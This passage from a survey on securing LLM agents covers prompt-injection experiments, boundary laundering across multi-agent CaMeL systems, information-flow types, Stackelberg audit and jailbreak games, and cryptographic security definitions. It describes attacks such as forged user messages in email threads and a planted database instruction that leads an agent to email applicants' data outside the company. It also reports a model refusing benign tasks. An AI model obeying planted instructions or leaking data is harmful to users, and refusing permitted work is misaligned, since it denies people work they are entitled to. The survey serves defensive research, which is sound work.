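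They also tested how models respond to false claims of permission. The user asked an email assistant only for a summary, while another model repeatedly revised an outsider's email to make the assistant send a reply. The revised emails succeeded in 96.7% of 150 scenarios against Claude Sonnet 4.6, compared with 0.67% for the original emails. The most common method was to forge an earlier message from the user inside a quoted thread, which the assistant mistook for the user's own instruction.

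These results show that the model alone is unreliable at deciding what is permitted. They are not evidence against the guarantees described so far, because no monitor checked the model's calls to `send_email`, and the assistant was instructed not to ask the user before sending. A plan for writing a summary has no step that sends email, so an agent restricted to that plan would not have sent any of these replies.

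An explicit rule helped in another of their tests. A colleague's message asked the model to do an internal task that the user had authorised, and also to write to an outsider, which the user had not authorised. GPT-5.2 wrote to the outsider in 65% of 100 scenarios, GPT-5.4 in 34% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6%. When the user added that mail to outsiders needed their approval, the rate fell to 12% for GPT-5.2 and to zero for the other two. A monitor could enforce that rule without relying on the model to follow it.

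*Prompt Injection Defense in 2026*, a guide from HOL, which sells a monitor for coding agents, applies the impossibility argument only to defences that separate data from instructions. But the theorem covers any policy, including a monitor's, that receives the same evidence in both situations. HOL recommends checking each proposed action against the task, the destination and the agent's permissions, whether or not anything has deceived the model. Such a check can reject a refund that has no recorded approval. It is less useful when an email claims that an important client will leave unless the assistant confirms a meeting today, because the company may have no record that shows whether the claim is true.

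## Combining secure parts, and what category theory adds

Many products divide a task among several agents, one of which calls the others as tools. Protecting each agent separately does not always protect the whole system. Peters-Gill and colleagues connected three agents, each running CaMeL, and one planted instruction still caused the system to send private data to an outside address.

### An instruction that crosses between agents

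The system has an orchestrator, which receives the user's request, and two agents that it can call. The SQL agent reads a company database, and the notification agent sends emails and Slack messages. The user asks for a summary of all job applicants to go to Julie on Slack. An attacker has planted an instruction in the database to email the applicants' data to an outside address. In simplified form, the orchestrator's planner writes this program:

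```
info    = sql_agent("Retrieve the job applicant information")
summary = ask_quarantined("Summarise this", info)
notification_agent("Send this to Julie on Slack: " + summary)
```

Each agent has its own planner, which writes a program from the text it receives.

| Agent | Text its planner receives | Effect of the planted instruction on its program |
|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator | the user's request | none |
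| SQL agent | the request for applicant information | none |
| Notification agent | the request to message Julie, followed by the summary | adds an email to the attacker's address |

The first two planners never receive the database text. But the orchestrator appends the summary to its instruction for the notification agent. That agent treats everything its caller sends as coming from its user, so its planner receives the planted instruction and follows it. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering, because untrusted data becomes trusted by crossing from one agent to another.

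CaMeL's guarantee assumes that the user's message is trustworthy. It did not apply to the notification agent, whose "user" was a program that had inserted database text into the message. The three agents ran without policies on tool calls, but a rule in the notification agent requiring a trusted recipient would probably have allowed the email anyway, because the attacker's address appeared in that agent's program as if the user had supplied it.

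### When separate protection is enough

Protecting each agent separately does stop attacks that have to take over one particular agent. In the OMNI-Leak attack, public data makes an SQL agent query a private database. The attack requires the SQL agent's planner to add a call. CaMeL prevents this, and the attack failed in all five trials.

An agent has control-flow integrity if its tool calls follow a plan that depends only on the user's instruction and other trusted information, such as tool descriptions. Untrusted data may still determine which branch of the plan the agent follows, as in CaMeL.

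Peters-Gill and colleagues prove that individual control-flow integrity is not enough in a tree of two or more agents if any tool returns untrusted data. They assume that a user can ask any agent to call one tool and use the result in a call to another. Let *A* be the agent with the untrusted tool. There are two cases:

1. If *A* can call another agent, some request makes *A* run the tool and put the result into its instruction to that agent. The other agent's plan then depends on untrusted data.
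2. If *A* only has a caller, some request makes the caller obtain the result from *A* and then call *A* again with an instruction that contains it. On the second call, *A*'s own plan depends on untrusted data.

The proof shows that some requests are unsafe, but many ordinary requests may still be safe. It depends on agents being able to put tool results into their instructions to each other, so preventing this might be a repair.

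### A separate channel for data

The repaired system, multi-CaMeL, splits each call between agents into an instruction and a set of named values:

```
notification_agent(
    message   = "Send the provided summary to Julie on Slack",
    variables = {"summary": summary})
```

The notification agent's planner reads only `message`. Its program fetches the summary by name at run time, so the planted text never reaches the planner. The interpreter rejects any call whose `message` depends on a tool result. It also keeps the tags on the named values, so a policy in the receiving agent can still check where they came from.

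Peters-Gill and colleagues justify the guarantee for the whole system by taking the orchestrator's plan and replacing each call to another agent with that agent's plan. Every instruction depends only on trusted text, so the combined plan does too.

An attacker can still influence the values the plan uses. In one recorded run, the system reads Dora's email address from her website and invites that address to the company's Slack workspace. Anyone who can edit the website can choose who gets the invitation. A policy could prevent this, but the tests ran without one.

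The argument also assumes that the interpreter tracks every dependency on a tool result. Multi-CaMeL extends CaMeL's interpreter, so it also does not track assignments on branches that did not run. It does not retry failed programs, so it avoids the leak that repeated attempts would create. The guarantee covers only trees, in which every agent except the orchestrator has exactly one caller. Agents that share a memory or message each other in a loop may have no clear point at which to separate instructions from data.

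### Nine attacks and many lost tasks

To test the repair, Peters-Gill and colleagues built MultiAgentDojo, which divides the tools of each AgentDojo suite among two to four agents under an orchestrator. They ran 949 security cases with each of five models and measured utility on 97 tasks without attacks. The table shows percentages, and "separate" means that each agent runs CaMeL without the repair.

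| Model | Attack success, no CaMeL | Attack success, separate | Attack success, multi-CaMeL | Utility, no CaMeL | Utility, separate | Utility, multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 69.1 | 53.6 | 52.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 86.6 | 73.2 | 66.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 78.4 | 38.1 | 24.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 76.3 | 42.3 | 26.8 |
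| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 27.8 | 13.4 | 7.2 |

Averaged over the models, the attack success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% with separate protection and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. The 0.2% corresponds to nine successful attacks in 4,745 runs, all by boundary laundering. So few successes give little evidence of how much the repair helps, and for each model the 95% interval for multi-CaMeL's attack success rate extends to 0.4%, close to the rates with separate protection. The attacks were also fixed in advance, and none succeeded against GPT-5.5 even without protection. The main support for the repair is therefore the argument about plans.

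Peters-Gill and colleagues say the repair generally causes only a modest further loss of utility. But multi-CaMeL completed over a third fewer tasks than separate protection with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and about a tenth fewer with GPT-5.5. Claude Fable 5 often refused tasks that contained no attack, perhaps because it associated the benchmark with attacks. On the 45 tasks without refusals, it completed 91.1% without CaMeL and 84.4% with either form of protection.

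The repair reduced task completion less on AssetOpsBench, a benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks. Separate protection reduced the share of completed tasks by 21.6 percentage points on average, and multi-CaMeL reduced it by another 3.2. Most failures on the two benchmarks occurred because the planner had committed to a program before seeing any data. In several AssetOpsBench runs, an agent could not find data for the requested period and returned data for a nearby period, which the caller's program used without detecting the difference.

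### Secure machines that leak when connected

Security researchers met a related problem in the 1980s. McCullough (1988), in *Noninterference and the composability of security properties*, asked whether connecting secure systems produces a secure system. A later report he co-wrote, *Romulus, a Computer Security Properties Modeling Environment* (Brackin, Foley and colleagues, 1996), gives an example with two machines that each satisfy deducibility security. This property extends noninterference to machines that can respond to the same input in different ways, and requires that whatever an outsider observes be compatible with every possible sequence of secret inputs.

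Machine *A* can receive and send any number of secret messages. At some point it sends a public stop signal, then publicly reports whether the total number of secret messages it has received and sent so far is odd or even. The report reveals nothing about what *A* received, because *A* may have sent one more secret message and so changed the total from odd to even. Machine *B* works the same way but receives the stop signal from outside.

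Now suppose the machines are connected so that *A* sends its secret messages and the stop signal to *B*, and *B* sends its secret messages to *A*. They exchange three messages, and *A* also receives one from a user.

| | Counted by *A* | Counted by *B* |
|---|---|---|
| Messages between *A* and *B* | 3 | 3 |
| Secret message from the user | 1 | 0 |
| Public report | even | odd |

The two reports would be the same without the user's message. Since they differ, an outsider knows that somebody sent a secret message. An extra message from *A* no longer hides this, because *B* counts it too.

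Brackin and colleagues solve the problem with a stricter property called restrictiveness. Roughly, a secret input must not change any part of the machine's state that affects its public behaviour. *A* and *B* violate this because each secret message changes the count on which the public report is based. Connecting two restrictive machines always produces a restrictive machine. For the deterministic machines that Goguen and Meseguer studied, restrictiveness is the same as noninterference, so the example depends on the machines being nondeterministic. Agents are also nondeterministic when their models sample their answers.

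Feedback also affects whether security properties hold when systems are combined. Zakinthinos and Lee (1995) proved that noninterference still holds after composition if no output returns to an earlier part of the system. McLean (1994), in *A General Theory of Composition for Trace Sets*, found that many related properties still hold when systems run side by side or in a chain, but that feedback often breaks them. An orchestrator that calls an agent, reads its answer and calls it again creates feedback. The three-agent attack, however, would work even in a one-way chain, because the notification agent treats untrusted input as trusted.

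### Objects, arrows and functors

Category theory is a branch of mathematics about composition. A category consists of objects and of arrows between them. An arrow *f* from *X* to *Y* followed by an arrow *g* from *Y* to *Z* gives a composite arrow *g* ∘ *f* from *X* to *Z*. Grouping makes no difference:

h ∘ (g ∘ f) = (h ∘ g) ∘ f

Every object also has an identity arrow, which changes nothing when composed with another arrow. For example, the objects could be types of data and the arrows could be programs. A program that turns an email into a summary and one that turns a summary into a list of names compose into a program that turns an email into a list of names.

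In these terms, a guarantee composes if the secure arrows form a category. Identity arrows must be secure, and composing two secure arrows must give another secure arrow. CaMeL agents that exchange plain text don't meet this requirement. The definition makes the requirement precise, but someone still has to prove that each property meets it.

A functor *F* maps one category to another (or to itself) and preserves identities and composition:

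F(g ∘ f) = F(g) ∘ F(f)

Lists are a simple example. *F* turns the type "mail" into the type "list of mails", and turns a program for one mail into a program that processes every mail in a list. Processing the whole list with *f* and then with *g* gives the same result as processing it once with a program that runs *f* and then *g* on each mail.

*A Unified Compositional View of Attack Tree Metrics* (2025) defines attack tree metrics as functors. An attack tree breaks an attacker's goal into smaller steps, and a metric assigns the tree a value, such as the cost of the cheapest attack. Because the metric is a functor, the value of the whole tree follows from the values of its parts. For example, the metric adds the costs of two separate steps if the attacker needs both, and takes the lower cost if either is enough.

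### Wrapping data at a label

The best-established use of category theory in information-flow security is a type that acts as a sealed wrapper. *A Core Calculus of Dependency* (Abadi, Banerjee and colleagues, 1999) introduced a small programming language with such wrappers and showed that it could express several kinds of dependency between parts of a program, including secure information flow.

Write T(*A*) for a value of type *A* sealed as secret. The language has two operations for sealed values:

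seal: from a : A, get seal(a) : T(A)

bind: from x : T(A) and f : A → B, get bind(x, f) : B, provided that B is protected

A type is protected if everything in it that could reveal the secret is sealed. T(*B*) is protected, and so is a pair of sealed values, but a plain boolean is not. A monad is a functor with operations for wrapping values and for chaining computations on them, the latter called bind. In an ordinary monad, bind always returns a result in the same kind of wrapper. *The Duality of Information Flow* (2026) points out that Abadi and colleagues instead allow the result to have any protected type.

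A program can therefore double a sealed salary or test whether it exceeds 90,000, but the result stays sealed. The program has to open the salary with `bind` before branching on it, so the rule covers implicit flows too. Chaudhuri's *Liberalizing Dependency* studies variants that restrict only explicit flows.

It follows that a program *f* from sealed salaries to plain booleans must always return the same answer. To see why, compare what an insider and an outsider can distinguish. The insider sees a sealed salary as a number, while every sealed salary looks to the outsider like the same closed box, written •. Both see the same boolean. Every operation in the language is consistent across the two views: hiding the secrets and then running the operation gives the same result as running it and then hiding the secrets. Consistent operations compose into consistent programs, so for every salary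 *s*

f_insider(s) = f_outsider(•)

The right-hand side does not contain *s*, so *f* gives the same answer for 84,000 and 91,000. This property is noninterference, and the proof covers every program written with these operations.

*Sheaf semantics of termination-insensitive noninterference* (2022) develops this idea for any number of security levels. It represents each type as a family of sets, one per level, with functions that remove information hidden from lower levels. The result does not cover what an observer learns from whether a program finishes. The categorical model also justifies reasoning rules for more expressive types, which the original models did not support. Abadi and colleagues had proved noninterference for other languages by translating those languages into their own. *Modalities, Cohesion, and Information Flow* (2018) notes that they did not state a noninterference theorem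 for their own language, and supplies one.

The same wrapper would have exposed the mistake in the three-agent system. Let T now mean "sealed as untrusted", and suppose an agent's instruction must be plain text. The summary has type T(Text), as does any instruction that contains it, so a type checker would reject the orchestrator's call before the program ran. Multi-CaMeL's interpreter makes essentially the same check during the run, using tags. Labels or types are therefore enough to stop the attack, and category theory helps to prove that their rules work for every program. Peters-Gill and colleagues assume, rather than prove, that their interpreter enforces the rule correctly.

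### Cryptographic protocols as arrows

In *Categorical composable cryptography* (Broadbent and Karvonen, 2022), the objects of the category are resources, such as a shared key or a communication channel, and the arrows are protocols that turn one resource into another. A protocol is secure if a simulator with access only to an ideal resource, which is secure by definition, can reproduce everything an attacker achieves against the real protocol.

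The one-time pad, for example, turns a shared random key and a channel that an eavesdropper can read into a private channel. The sender combines each bit of the message *m* with a fresh bit of the key *k*:

c = m ⊕ k

where ⊕ flips the message bit if the key bit is 1. Since *k* is uniformly random, *c* is too, whatever the message. A simulator that knows only the message's length can therefore produce random bits that look exactly like the real transmission, so the eavesdropper learns nothing else about the message.

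Broadbent and Karvonen prove that, for any fixed set of attack models, the secure protocols form a symmetric monoidal category, so combining them in sequence or side by side preserves security. For example, if one protocol securely creates a key and the one-time pad securely turns that key into a private channel, then running one after the other is also secure. The attack models can include several dishonest participants who cooperate or act separately.

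The work contains proofs but no deployed system. Unlike labels, the categorical language provides a composition theorem that holds for many models of computation at once. Broadbent and Karvonen wrote in the first version, *Categorical composable cryptography* (2021), that they wanted cryptographers to be able to reason about composition without fixing every detail of a machine model. The framework also yields impossibility results, such as a proof that two parties cannot build a composable commitment, which would let one of them fix a secret choice now and reveal it later.

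A similar theorem for agents would require an ideal system to compare with the real one. Dongol's reference agent resembles such an ideal, but showing that relative security composes would need a separate proof.

### Categories of agents

*Mechanized Foundations of Structural Governance* (McCann, 2026) uses category theory to describe a running agent system called Mashin. It models a program as a tree of requests, in which each response determines the next branch. An arrow from *A* to *B* is a program that takes a value of type *A* and, if it finishes, returns one of type *B*. A governance operator adds four checks before each request and three steps after it, including a record of what happened. If a check fails, the program loops forever without carrying out the request.

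McCann's main theorem, proved in the proof assistant Rocq, is that every program run under this operator satisfies a property called `gov_safe`. The property tracks one flag, which starts as false, and allows input and output only while the flag is true. Any check sets the flag to true, even if the check's answer is "no", and the flag never returns to false. The property therefore excludes only input and output before the first check, so a program that made one check and then sent a thousand unchecked emails would satisfy it.

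Mashin's operator is stricter than the property requires, because it repeats the checks for every request. A separate theorem shows that a denied request causes no input or output. Together, these results give complete mediation within the model, provided no effect bypasses the operator.

McCann's model has no attacker and does not track where data came from. If the three-agent attack took place in Mashin, the notification agent's email would pass the checks as long as that agent had permission to send email. The applicants' data would leave the company without violating the theorem. The guarantee extends easily to combined programs because two programs in sequence form another program of the same type, which the theorem already covers. The proof works through the tree of requests step by step, so it would establish the same safety property without the vocabulary of category theory.

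McCann also tested the permission rules by comparing the deployed software with a small reference interpreter on over 70,000 random inputs. On the 188th input, the two disagreed about a request to execute a command, which the software had denied because its list of known permissions was missing one. After a correction, the tests found no further disagreements. The tests measured whether the software followed the specification, not whether it resisted attacks. In the list of limitations, McCann more cautiously describes the comparison as one between the formal model and the reference interpreter, not the deployed software.

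Wang (2026), in *Categorical Foundations of AI Agents*, defines categories for the language model, the agents and the workflows that connect them. In the language model category, an object is a partially ordered collection of basic operations, such as averaging or looking up a position. An arrow maps one collection to another and preserves the order and the correspondence between labels. Wang also studies final coalgebras, which collect all possible behaviours of a given kind of system and so provide a standard for deciding when two systems behave alike. None of the chapters concerns attackers, security properties or tests. Someone writing a security proof could use Wang's standard to compare an attacked agent with an unattacked one, but would first have to define what the attacker can do and see.

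*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) describes agents' interfaces with polynomial functors and applies them to safety properties of connected agents. A polynomial functor lists the requests an agent can make and the replies it can receive to each. If the mail assistant can only read mail or send it, its interface is

p(y) = y^Mail + y^{sent, refused}

where each term stands for a request and its exponent for the possible replies. Matching interfaces show that two agents fit together. This does not by itself rule out boundary laundering, because the planted instruction and a genuine one are both text. The interface would need separate types for trusted instructions and untrusted data, and some mechanism would have to stop programs from converting one into the other.

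*Towards a Category-theoretic Comparative Framework for Artificial General Intelligence* (2026) attaches certificates to agents. A certificate contains a theorem, a translation of its terms into the agent's design, and evidence that its premises hold. A certificate can carry over from one design to another if the translation between them preserves the theorem's meaning. The framework also defines an operator that combines the certificates of two agents into one for the composite, but the definition does not guarantee that such an operator exists for a given property. None can exist for deducibility security when machines are connected like *A* and *B*, because both machines have the property and the connected system does not.

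## Game theory and attackers who respond to the defence

The theorems described so far hold for every attacker of a stated kind. In a game-theoretic model, the attacker instead has a goal, and the defender looks for the defence that limits the damage when the attacker picks the best response to it. This matters most when the defender can't check everything. A monitor can compare every tool call with a rule, but a human reviewer can read only a few of the day's messages, and an attacker who learns which kinds the reviewer tends to skip will use those for the attack.

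*Game Theory Meets LLM and Agentic AI* (Zhu, 2025) distinguishes two basic models of conflict between attackers and defenders. In a Nash game, the players choose without knowing each other's choices. In a Stackelberg game, a leader commits to a strategy, and a follower observes it before responding. The defender is usually the leader, since defences tend to stay in place long enough for attackers to study them.

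### Random checks and an attacker who observes them

In a Stackelberg security game, the defender divides a limited number of checks among a set of targets, and the attacker chooses one target. Kim, Choo and colleagues (2026), in *Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation*, describe the standard payoffs, which consist of four numbers for each target *t*. In slightly simplified notation, they are:

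| | Target checked | Target unchecked |
|---|---|---|
| Defender's payoff | D₁(t) | D₀(t) |
| Attacker's payoff | A₁(t) | A₀(t) |

A check never hurts the defender or helps the attacker, so D₁(t) ≥ D₀(t) and A₀(t) ≥ A₁(t). The defender commits to checking each target with some probability xₜ. If the attacker chooses *t*, the expected payoffs are

D(t, x) = xₜ D₁(t) + (1 − xₜ) D₀(t)

A(t, x) = xₜ A₁(t) + (1 − xₜ) A₀(t)

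The attacker knows the probabilities *x* but not which targets the defender will check today. Write t*(x) for the target that maximises A(t, x). An allocation x* is in equilibrium if

D(t*(x*), x*) ≥ D(t*(x), x) for every allocation x that the defender can afford

or in words: no other affordable allocation leaves the defender better off once the attacker has responded to it. If several targets are equally good for the attacker, the usual convention is that the attacker picks the one that hurts the defender least.

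Suppose a company's reviewer can inspect either the assistant's outgoing mail or its calendar invitations each day, but not both. The company loses 10 from an attack through unchecked mail, 5 from one through unchecked invitations, and nothing from an attack through the channel being checked. Assume for now that the attacker gains exactly what the company loses, which makes the game zero-sum. If the reviewer checks mail with probability *p*, the expected loss is 10(1 − *p*) for an attack by mail and 5*p* for an attack by invitation.

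| Probability of checking mail | Loss from a mail attack | Loss from an invitation attack | Loss after the attacker's best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 1/2 | 5 | 2.5 | 5 |
| 2/3 | 3.33 | 3.33 | 3.33 |
| 1 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

The best allocation makes both channels equally attractive:

10(1 − p) = 5p, so p = 2/3

If mail were checked more often, the attacker would switch to invitations, and if it were checked less often, mail would be the better target. Random checks therefore reduce the loss to 3.33, while with any fixed schedule the loss is at least 5.

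### When an assumption fails

The figure of 3.33 depends on the numbers and rules of the game. The next table keeps the reviewer's allocation at 2/3 and changes one assumption at a time.

| What is really the case | Loss with p = 2/3 | Lowest attainable loss |
|---|---|---|
| Everything as assumed | 3.33 | 3.33 |
| A mail attack costs 20 | 6.67 | 4, by checking mail with probability 4/5 |
| A check catches only half of the attacks | 6.67 | 5, by always checking mail |
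| The attacker learns each day's choice in advance | 6.67 | 5, by always checking mail |

The loss doubles in each case, and the reviewer cannot tell this from the calculation alone. In the last two cases, a fixed schedule also becomes the best choice, so there is no reason to randomise.

The attacker's gains may also differ from the company's losses. Suppose a successful attack is worth 4 to the attacker by mail and 8 by invitation, while the company's losses stay at 10 and 5. If the reviewer checks mail with a probability just above 1/3, the attacker still slightly prefers invitations, and the company's expected loss is only about 1.67. But if the reviewer has misjudged the attacker and the attack comes by mail, the expected loss is nearly 6.67. The zero-sum allocation, which checks mail with probability 2/3, is more cautious because it keeps the expected loss at 3.33 whichever channel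 the attacker chooses.

### Proposals for AI audits

Police at Los Angeles International Airport, the US Coast Guard and the Federal Air Marshals have used Stackelberg security games to plan patrols. Kim and colleagues propose three uses for these games in AI.

In the first game, an auditor protects the human preference data used to train a model. The auditor commits to a randomized policy for rechecking samples and annotators, and the attacker chooses which samples to corrupt. In the second, an evaluator divides reviewers among domains such as coding and medicine, and the attacker exploits a domain with little oversight. In the third, a provider assigns models of different cost and reliability to different tasks, and the attacker aims malicious prompts at tasks assigned to weak models. The "attacker" in the second and third games can also represent unintended failures, with the defender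 preparing for the worst case.

All three would use a Stackelberg equilibrium, but the work is a proposal with no theorem, simulation or test on a model. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that estimating the payoffs is difficult. The auditor would have to know how much harm each corrupted sample does after training, despite noisy data and annotators who may collude. A language model also has an open-ended range of tasks and failures, unlike an airport with a list of checkpoints. The standard payoffs depend only on which target was attacked and whether it was checked, which fits poorly with agents because several harmless-looking tool calls can combine into an attack.

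Kim and colleagues concede that attackers rarely observe an entire audit policy, but they defend the assumption as cautious because a policy that withstands partial leaks is likely to withstand milder conditions. This is right in a zero-sum game, where an attacker can't do better with less information. But in the example where attacker and defender have different aims, the defender relies on the attacker noticing that mail is the less rewarding channel. An attacker who has not observed the policy might attack by mail and do four times as much damage.

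### Jailbreaks as a sequence of moves

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to produce something its developer trained it to refuse. In *Toward a Dynamic Stackelberg Game-Theoretic Framework for Agentic AI Defense*, Han and Zhu (2025) model a jailbreak attempt as a conversation between two players. After an opening prompt, the defender accepts, rejects or redirects the request, and the attacker sees this response before writing the next prompt. If a jailbreak occurs, the attacker receives 1 and the defender receives −1. Otherwise, both receive 0.

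The solution concept is a subgame-perfect Stackelberg equilibrium, in which each player's choice is the best one from every point in the conversation onwards. In principle, one finds it by working backwards from the possible endings. This reasoning shows why a response that looks safe can be a mistake. For example, if the defender redirects a suspicious role-play request to a safer topic, the attacker may use the new topic for a follow-up question that succeeds.

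With these payoffs, though, refusing every request is an optimal strategy, because a defender who does so never loses anything. A useful version of the game would need a penalty for refusing honest requests.

Nobody can work backwards through all possible conversations, so Han and Zhu also define a local condition. Let *v* be 1 if the current prompt produces a jailbreak and 0 if it doesn't, and let *v̄* be the average success rate of similar prompts. The conversation is in a local ε-equilibrium if

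v = 0 and v̄ ≤ ε

or in words: the current prompt fails, and at most a share ε of its neighbours succeed. This is weaker than an ordinary equilibrium because it limits the average neighbour and not the best one. If one neighbour in a hundred works, the condition holds with ε = 0.01, and an attacker who keeps trying will probably find it.

Han and Zhu's defence, Purple Agent, searches for jailbreaks itself. It starts from the current prompt and grows a tree of variations, a technique borrowed from robot path planning. It stores every prompt that produced a jailbreak, whether in the real conversation or in its own simulation, and blocks new prompts that are close in meaning to a stored one. Han and Zhu tested it on four models but proved no theorem about it. The table shows the average number of jailbreaks in 100 rounds. The guided search concentrates on conversations that have already led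 to jailbreaks.

| Model | Basic search, no defence | Basic search, Purple Agent | Guided search, no defence | Guided search, Purple Agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 34.8 | 7.2 | 46.4 | 17.7 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 27.2 | 19.4 | 33.8 | 27.2 |
| Qwen-Plus | 29.4 | 7.4 | 31.0 | 18.0 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 26.2 | 14.2 | 36.0 | 23.4 |

When the attacker ran 200 rounds of guided search against DeepSeek-V3, Purple Agent reduced the average from 79.0 to 39.4. It blocked only about 19 prompts per run, so even if each block stopped a jailbreak, blocking would directly explain less than half of this drop. Han and Zhu take the small number of blocks as a sign of precision, but they did not report how many harmless prompts the defence would refuse. The attacker also used the same kind of tree search that the defence simulates, and did not try to move outside the blocked regions. The results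 are therefore weak evidence about the attacker the game describes, who responds to the defence.

### A defender with a limited budget

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove a theorem about a jailbreak game in *A Theoretical Game of Attacks via Compositional Skills*. The attacker hides a harmful goal behind a combination of disguises, such as role-play or metaphor. The defender filters both the prompt and the answer, and divides a budget *c* among all pairings of a goal with a combination. A larger share of the budget makes the filter more likely to catch that pairing. The attacker then chooses the combination that the filter catches least often.

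Let *n* be the number of possible combinations and *p*(*i*) the probability that the attacker has goal *i*. If effort spent on one combination gives no protection against any other, the attacker's success rate at equilibrium is

J = 1 − (c / n) · max p(i)

The defender does best by spreading the whole budget evenly over the combinations of disguises for the most likely goal. Suppose there is one goal, 20 disguises and a budget of 10. If the attacker uses one disguise at a time, there are 20 possible choices and attacks succeed half the time. If the attacker combines three, there are 1,140 and the success rate rises to 99.1%.

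Wu and colleagues check the formula in simulations and conclude that a larger defence budget alone cannot keep up with the attacker. This conclusion assumes that protection against one combination of disguises never carries over to another. If effort on any combination protected equally against all of them, a budget of 1 would stop every attack in the example. Real filters presumably lie between these extremes. The simplified payoff also counts every answer that passes the filter as a full success, although combining more disguises can make the answer less useful to the attacker. Wu and colleagues account for this trade-off in an extended version of the game.

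They also analyse a defence that deceives the attacker. The defender pretends to have a weak spot by accepting some malicious requests and returning harmless, uninformative answers. The attacker settles on that disguise, and the defender concentrates the budget there. In the example, a budget of 1 again reduces the attacker's success rate to zero. But the theorem assumes that the attacker is fooled, and one who tests whether the answers are useful might detect the deception.

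### Injections and deceptive mail

In these jailbreak games, the attacker is the user. *CoER* (2026) defines a game for indirect prompt injection, where the defender is an agent carrying out a user's task and the attacker writes text at fixed places in the tool results. It is a partially observable Markov game, in which the situation changes with each move and neither player sees all of it. The attacker sees the agent's public messages and tool calls, the surrounding text and earlier attempts, but not the agent's private instructions or reasoning. The attacker can inject text once at each place per run and can adapt later injections to what earlier ones achieved, whereas Dongol's attacker has to fix the injection schedule in advance.

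*LLM-Stackelberg Games* (Zhu, 2025) describes a game in which the attacker moves first. A sender uses a language model to write a deceptive email, and a recipient uses another to decide whether to click the link. Each player chooses a prompt that tells its model how to reason. In a reasoning equilibrium, the sender's prompt is the best one given how the recipient will respond, and the recipient's prompt is the best one for the message received. If the sender does not know the recipient's model, a conjectural equilibrium applies, in which the sender optimises against a guess about the recipient. Of the models the sender considers, the guess must be the one that most closely matches the recipient's real behaviour.

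Zhu illustrates this with a sender whose model produces a particular email with probability 0.94 and a recipient who clicks its link with probability 0.27:

0.94 × 0.27 ≈ 0.254

These probabilities are invented for the example, and the calculation counts all other emails as failures. The work has no theorem that bounds the attacker's success, no simulation and no test on real models. It offers a vocabulary for describing how an attacker might learn about a target, but no guidance yet for defenders.

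### How much defence deters an attack

In the two-channel game, the attacker always attacks because the game deducts nothing from its payoff for trying. If each attempt deducted more than 3.33, the attacker would do better not to attack. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (Majumdar and Chavan, 2026) studies how much a defender should spend to reach that point.

They begin with a theorem about repeated testing and repair. Suppose there are *N* possible attacks, and in every round the tests find each unrepaired attack with probability at least ε. Suppose also that every discovery leads to a working repair and that later updates never undo one. Each attack then survives a round with probability at most 1 − ε. Adding up the survival probabilities of all *N* attacks gives

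P(some attack still works after t rounds) ≤ N(1 − ε)ᵗ

The proof assistant Lean has checked the proof. With 1,000 attacks and ε = 1%, 991 rounds are enough to repair everything with at least 95% probability. But if each round reports only one attack, ε can be at most 0.1% while all 1,000 remain open, and the same bound then requires about 9,900 rounds. Repairs that stop whole families of attacks would reduce the number of rounds needed.

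The set of attacks may also grow, for example when a model accepts longer conversations. Under the same kind of assumptions, the defender eventually blocks each particular attack, but at any given moment some other attack may still work, and one is enough for a persistent attacker.

In the game that follows, the defender first chooses how much to invest in discovery, which prevents break-ins, and in repair after an attack, which shortens them. The attacker then decides how hard to search. Depending on the costs, the defender's best choice in the Stackelberg equilibrium is to fund both, one or neither. Majumdar and Chavan also derive the cheapest investment that makes attacking unprofitable. In one of their numerical experiments, faster repair shortens break-ins without making them less likely. Deterring injections may be expensive, because planting text in an email costs an attacker almost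 nothing.

### Security games in cryptography

In cryptography, a "security game" is a fixed experiment in which an adversary with stated powers interacts with a system and either wins or loses. Unlike the games studied in game theory, it has no payoffs or equilibrium. A theorem then bounds every efficient adversary's chance of winning, usually by showing that any adversary who did better could also solve a well-studied mathematical problem believed to be hard.

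*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (Villa, Kohno and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to controlling agents' access to tools and data. It describes any AI system as an "AIOracle" with two phases. LEARN turns data into a model, and INFER takes a prompt, a context and the model and returns a result. For an agent, the result is a program to run, such as one that fetches unread mail and calls the model again to summarise it.

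A predicate φ(prompt, context, result) is true if the result is correct, useful and harmless. Villa and colleagues state that nobody can implement φ as a program. It serves only to define two properties:

- **Completeness:** an AIOracle is *p*-complete if, for every efficient algorithm that chooses the prompt and context without receiving the model, φ is true with probability at least *p*.
- **Robustness:** the adversary may also have powers such as altering the training data, seeing the trained model or querying it. The adversary wins if φ is false, except in trivial cases, such as training the model to believe that elephants fly and then asking whether they do.

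The adversary's advantage is the increase over the failure rate that completeness already allows:

Adv = P(adversary wins) − (1 − p)

The system is secure up to ε if no efficient adversary has an advantage greater than ε. For example, with *p* = 0.95 and ε = 0.02, an efficient adversary wins at most 7% of the time.

Villa and colleagues' definition of completeness is stricter than their description of it as correct behaviour without an adversary, because any efficient algorithm can choose the context, including one that writes injections. They note that the completeness game is the same as the security game for an adversary who can only supply inputs. An agent that obeys planted instructions therefore fails the completeness test even if no adversary sees or queries the model.

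### Splitting a system into a proposer and a filter

The main decomposition result concerns a requirement with two parts, φ = φ₁ ∧ φ₂. One AIOracle proposes a result that should satisfy φ₂, and a second one accepts or rejects it according to φ₁. Villa and colleagues call the first "creative" and the second "boring". If the filter accepts, the user gets the result. Otherwise the user gets an empty one. The theorem states that if both parts are complete and secure, so is the combination. If their completeness probabilities are *p₁* and *p₂*, then

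p ≥ p₁ + p₂ − 1

If two parts meet their guarantees with probabilities 0.98 and 0.95, the combined system would meet its guarantee with probability at least 0.93. The proof sketch adds the two failure probabilities, 0.02 and 0.05. The same argument bounds the adversary's chance of winning.

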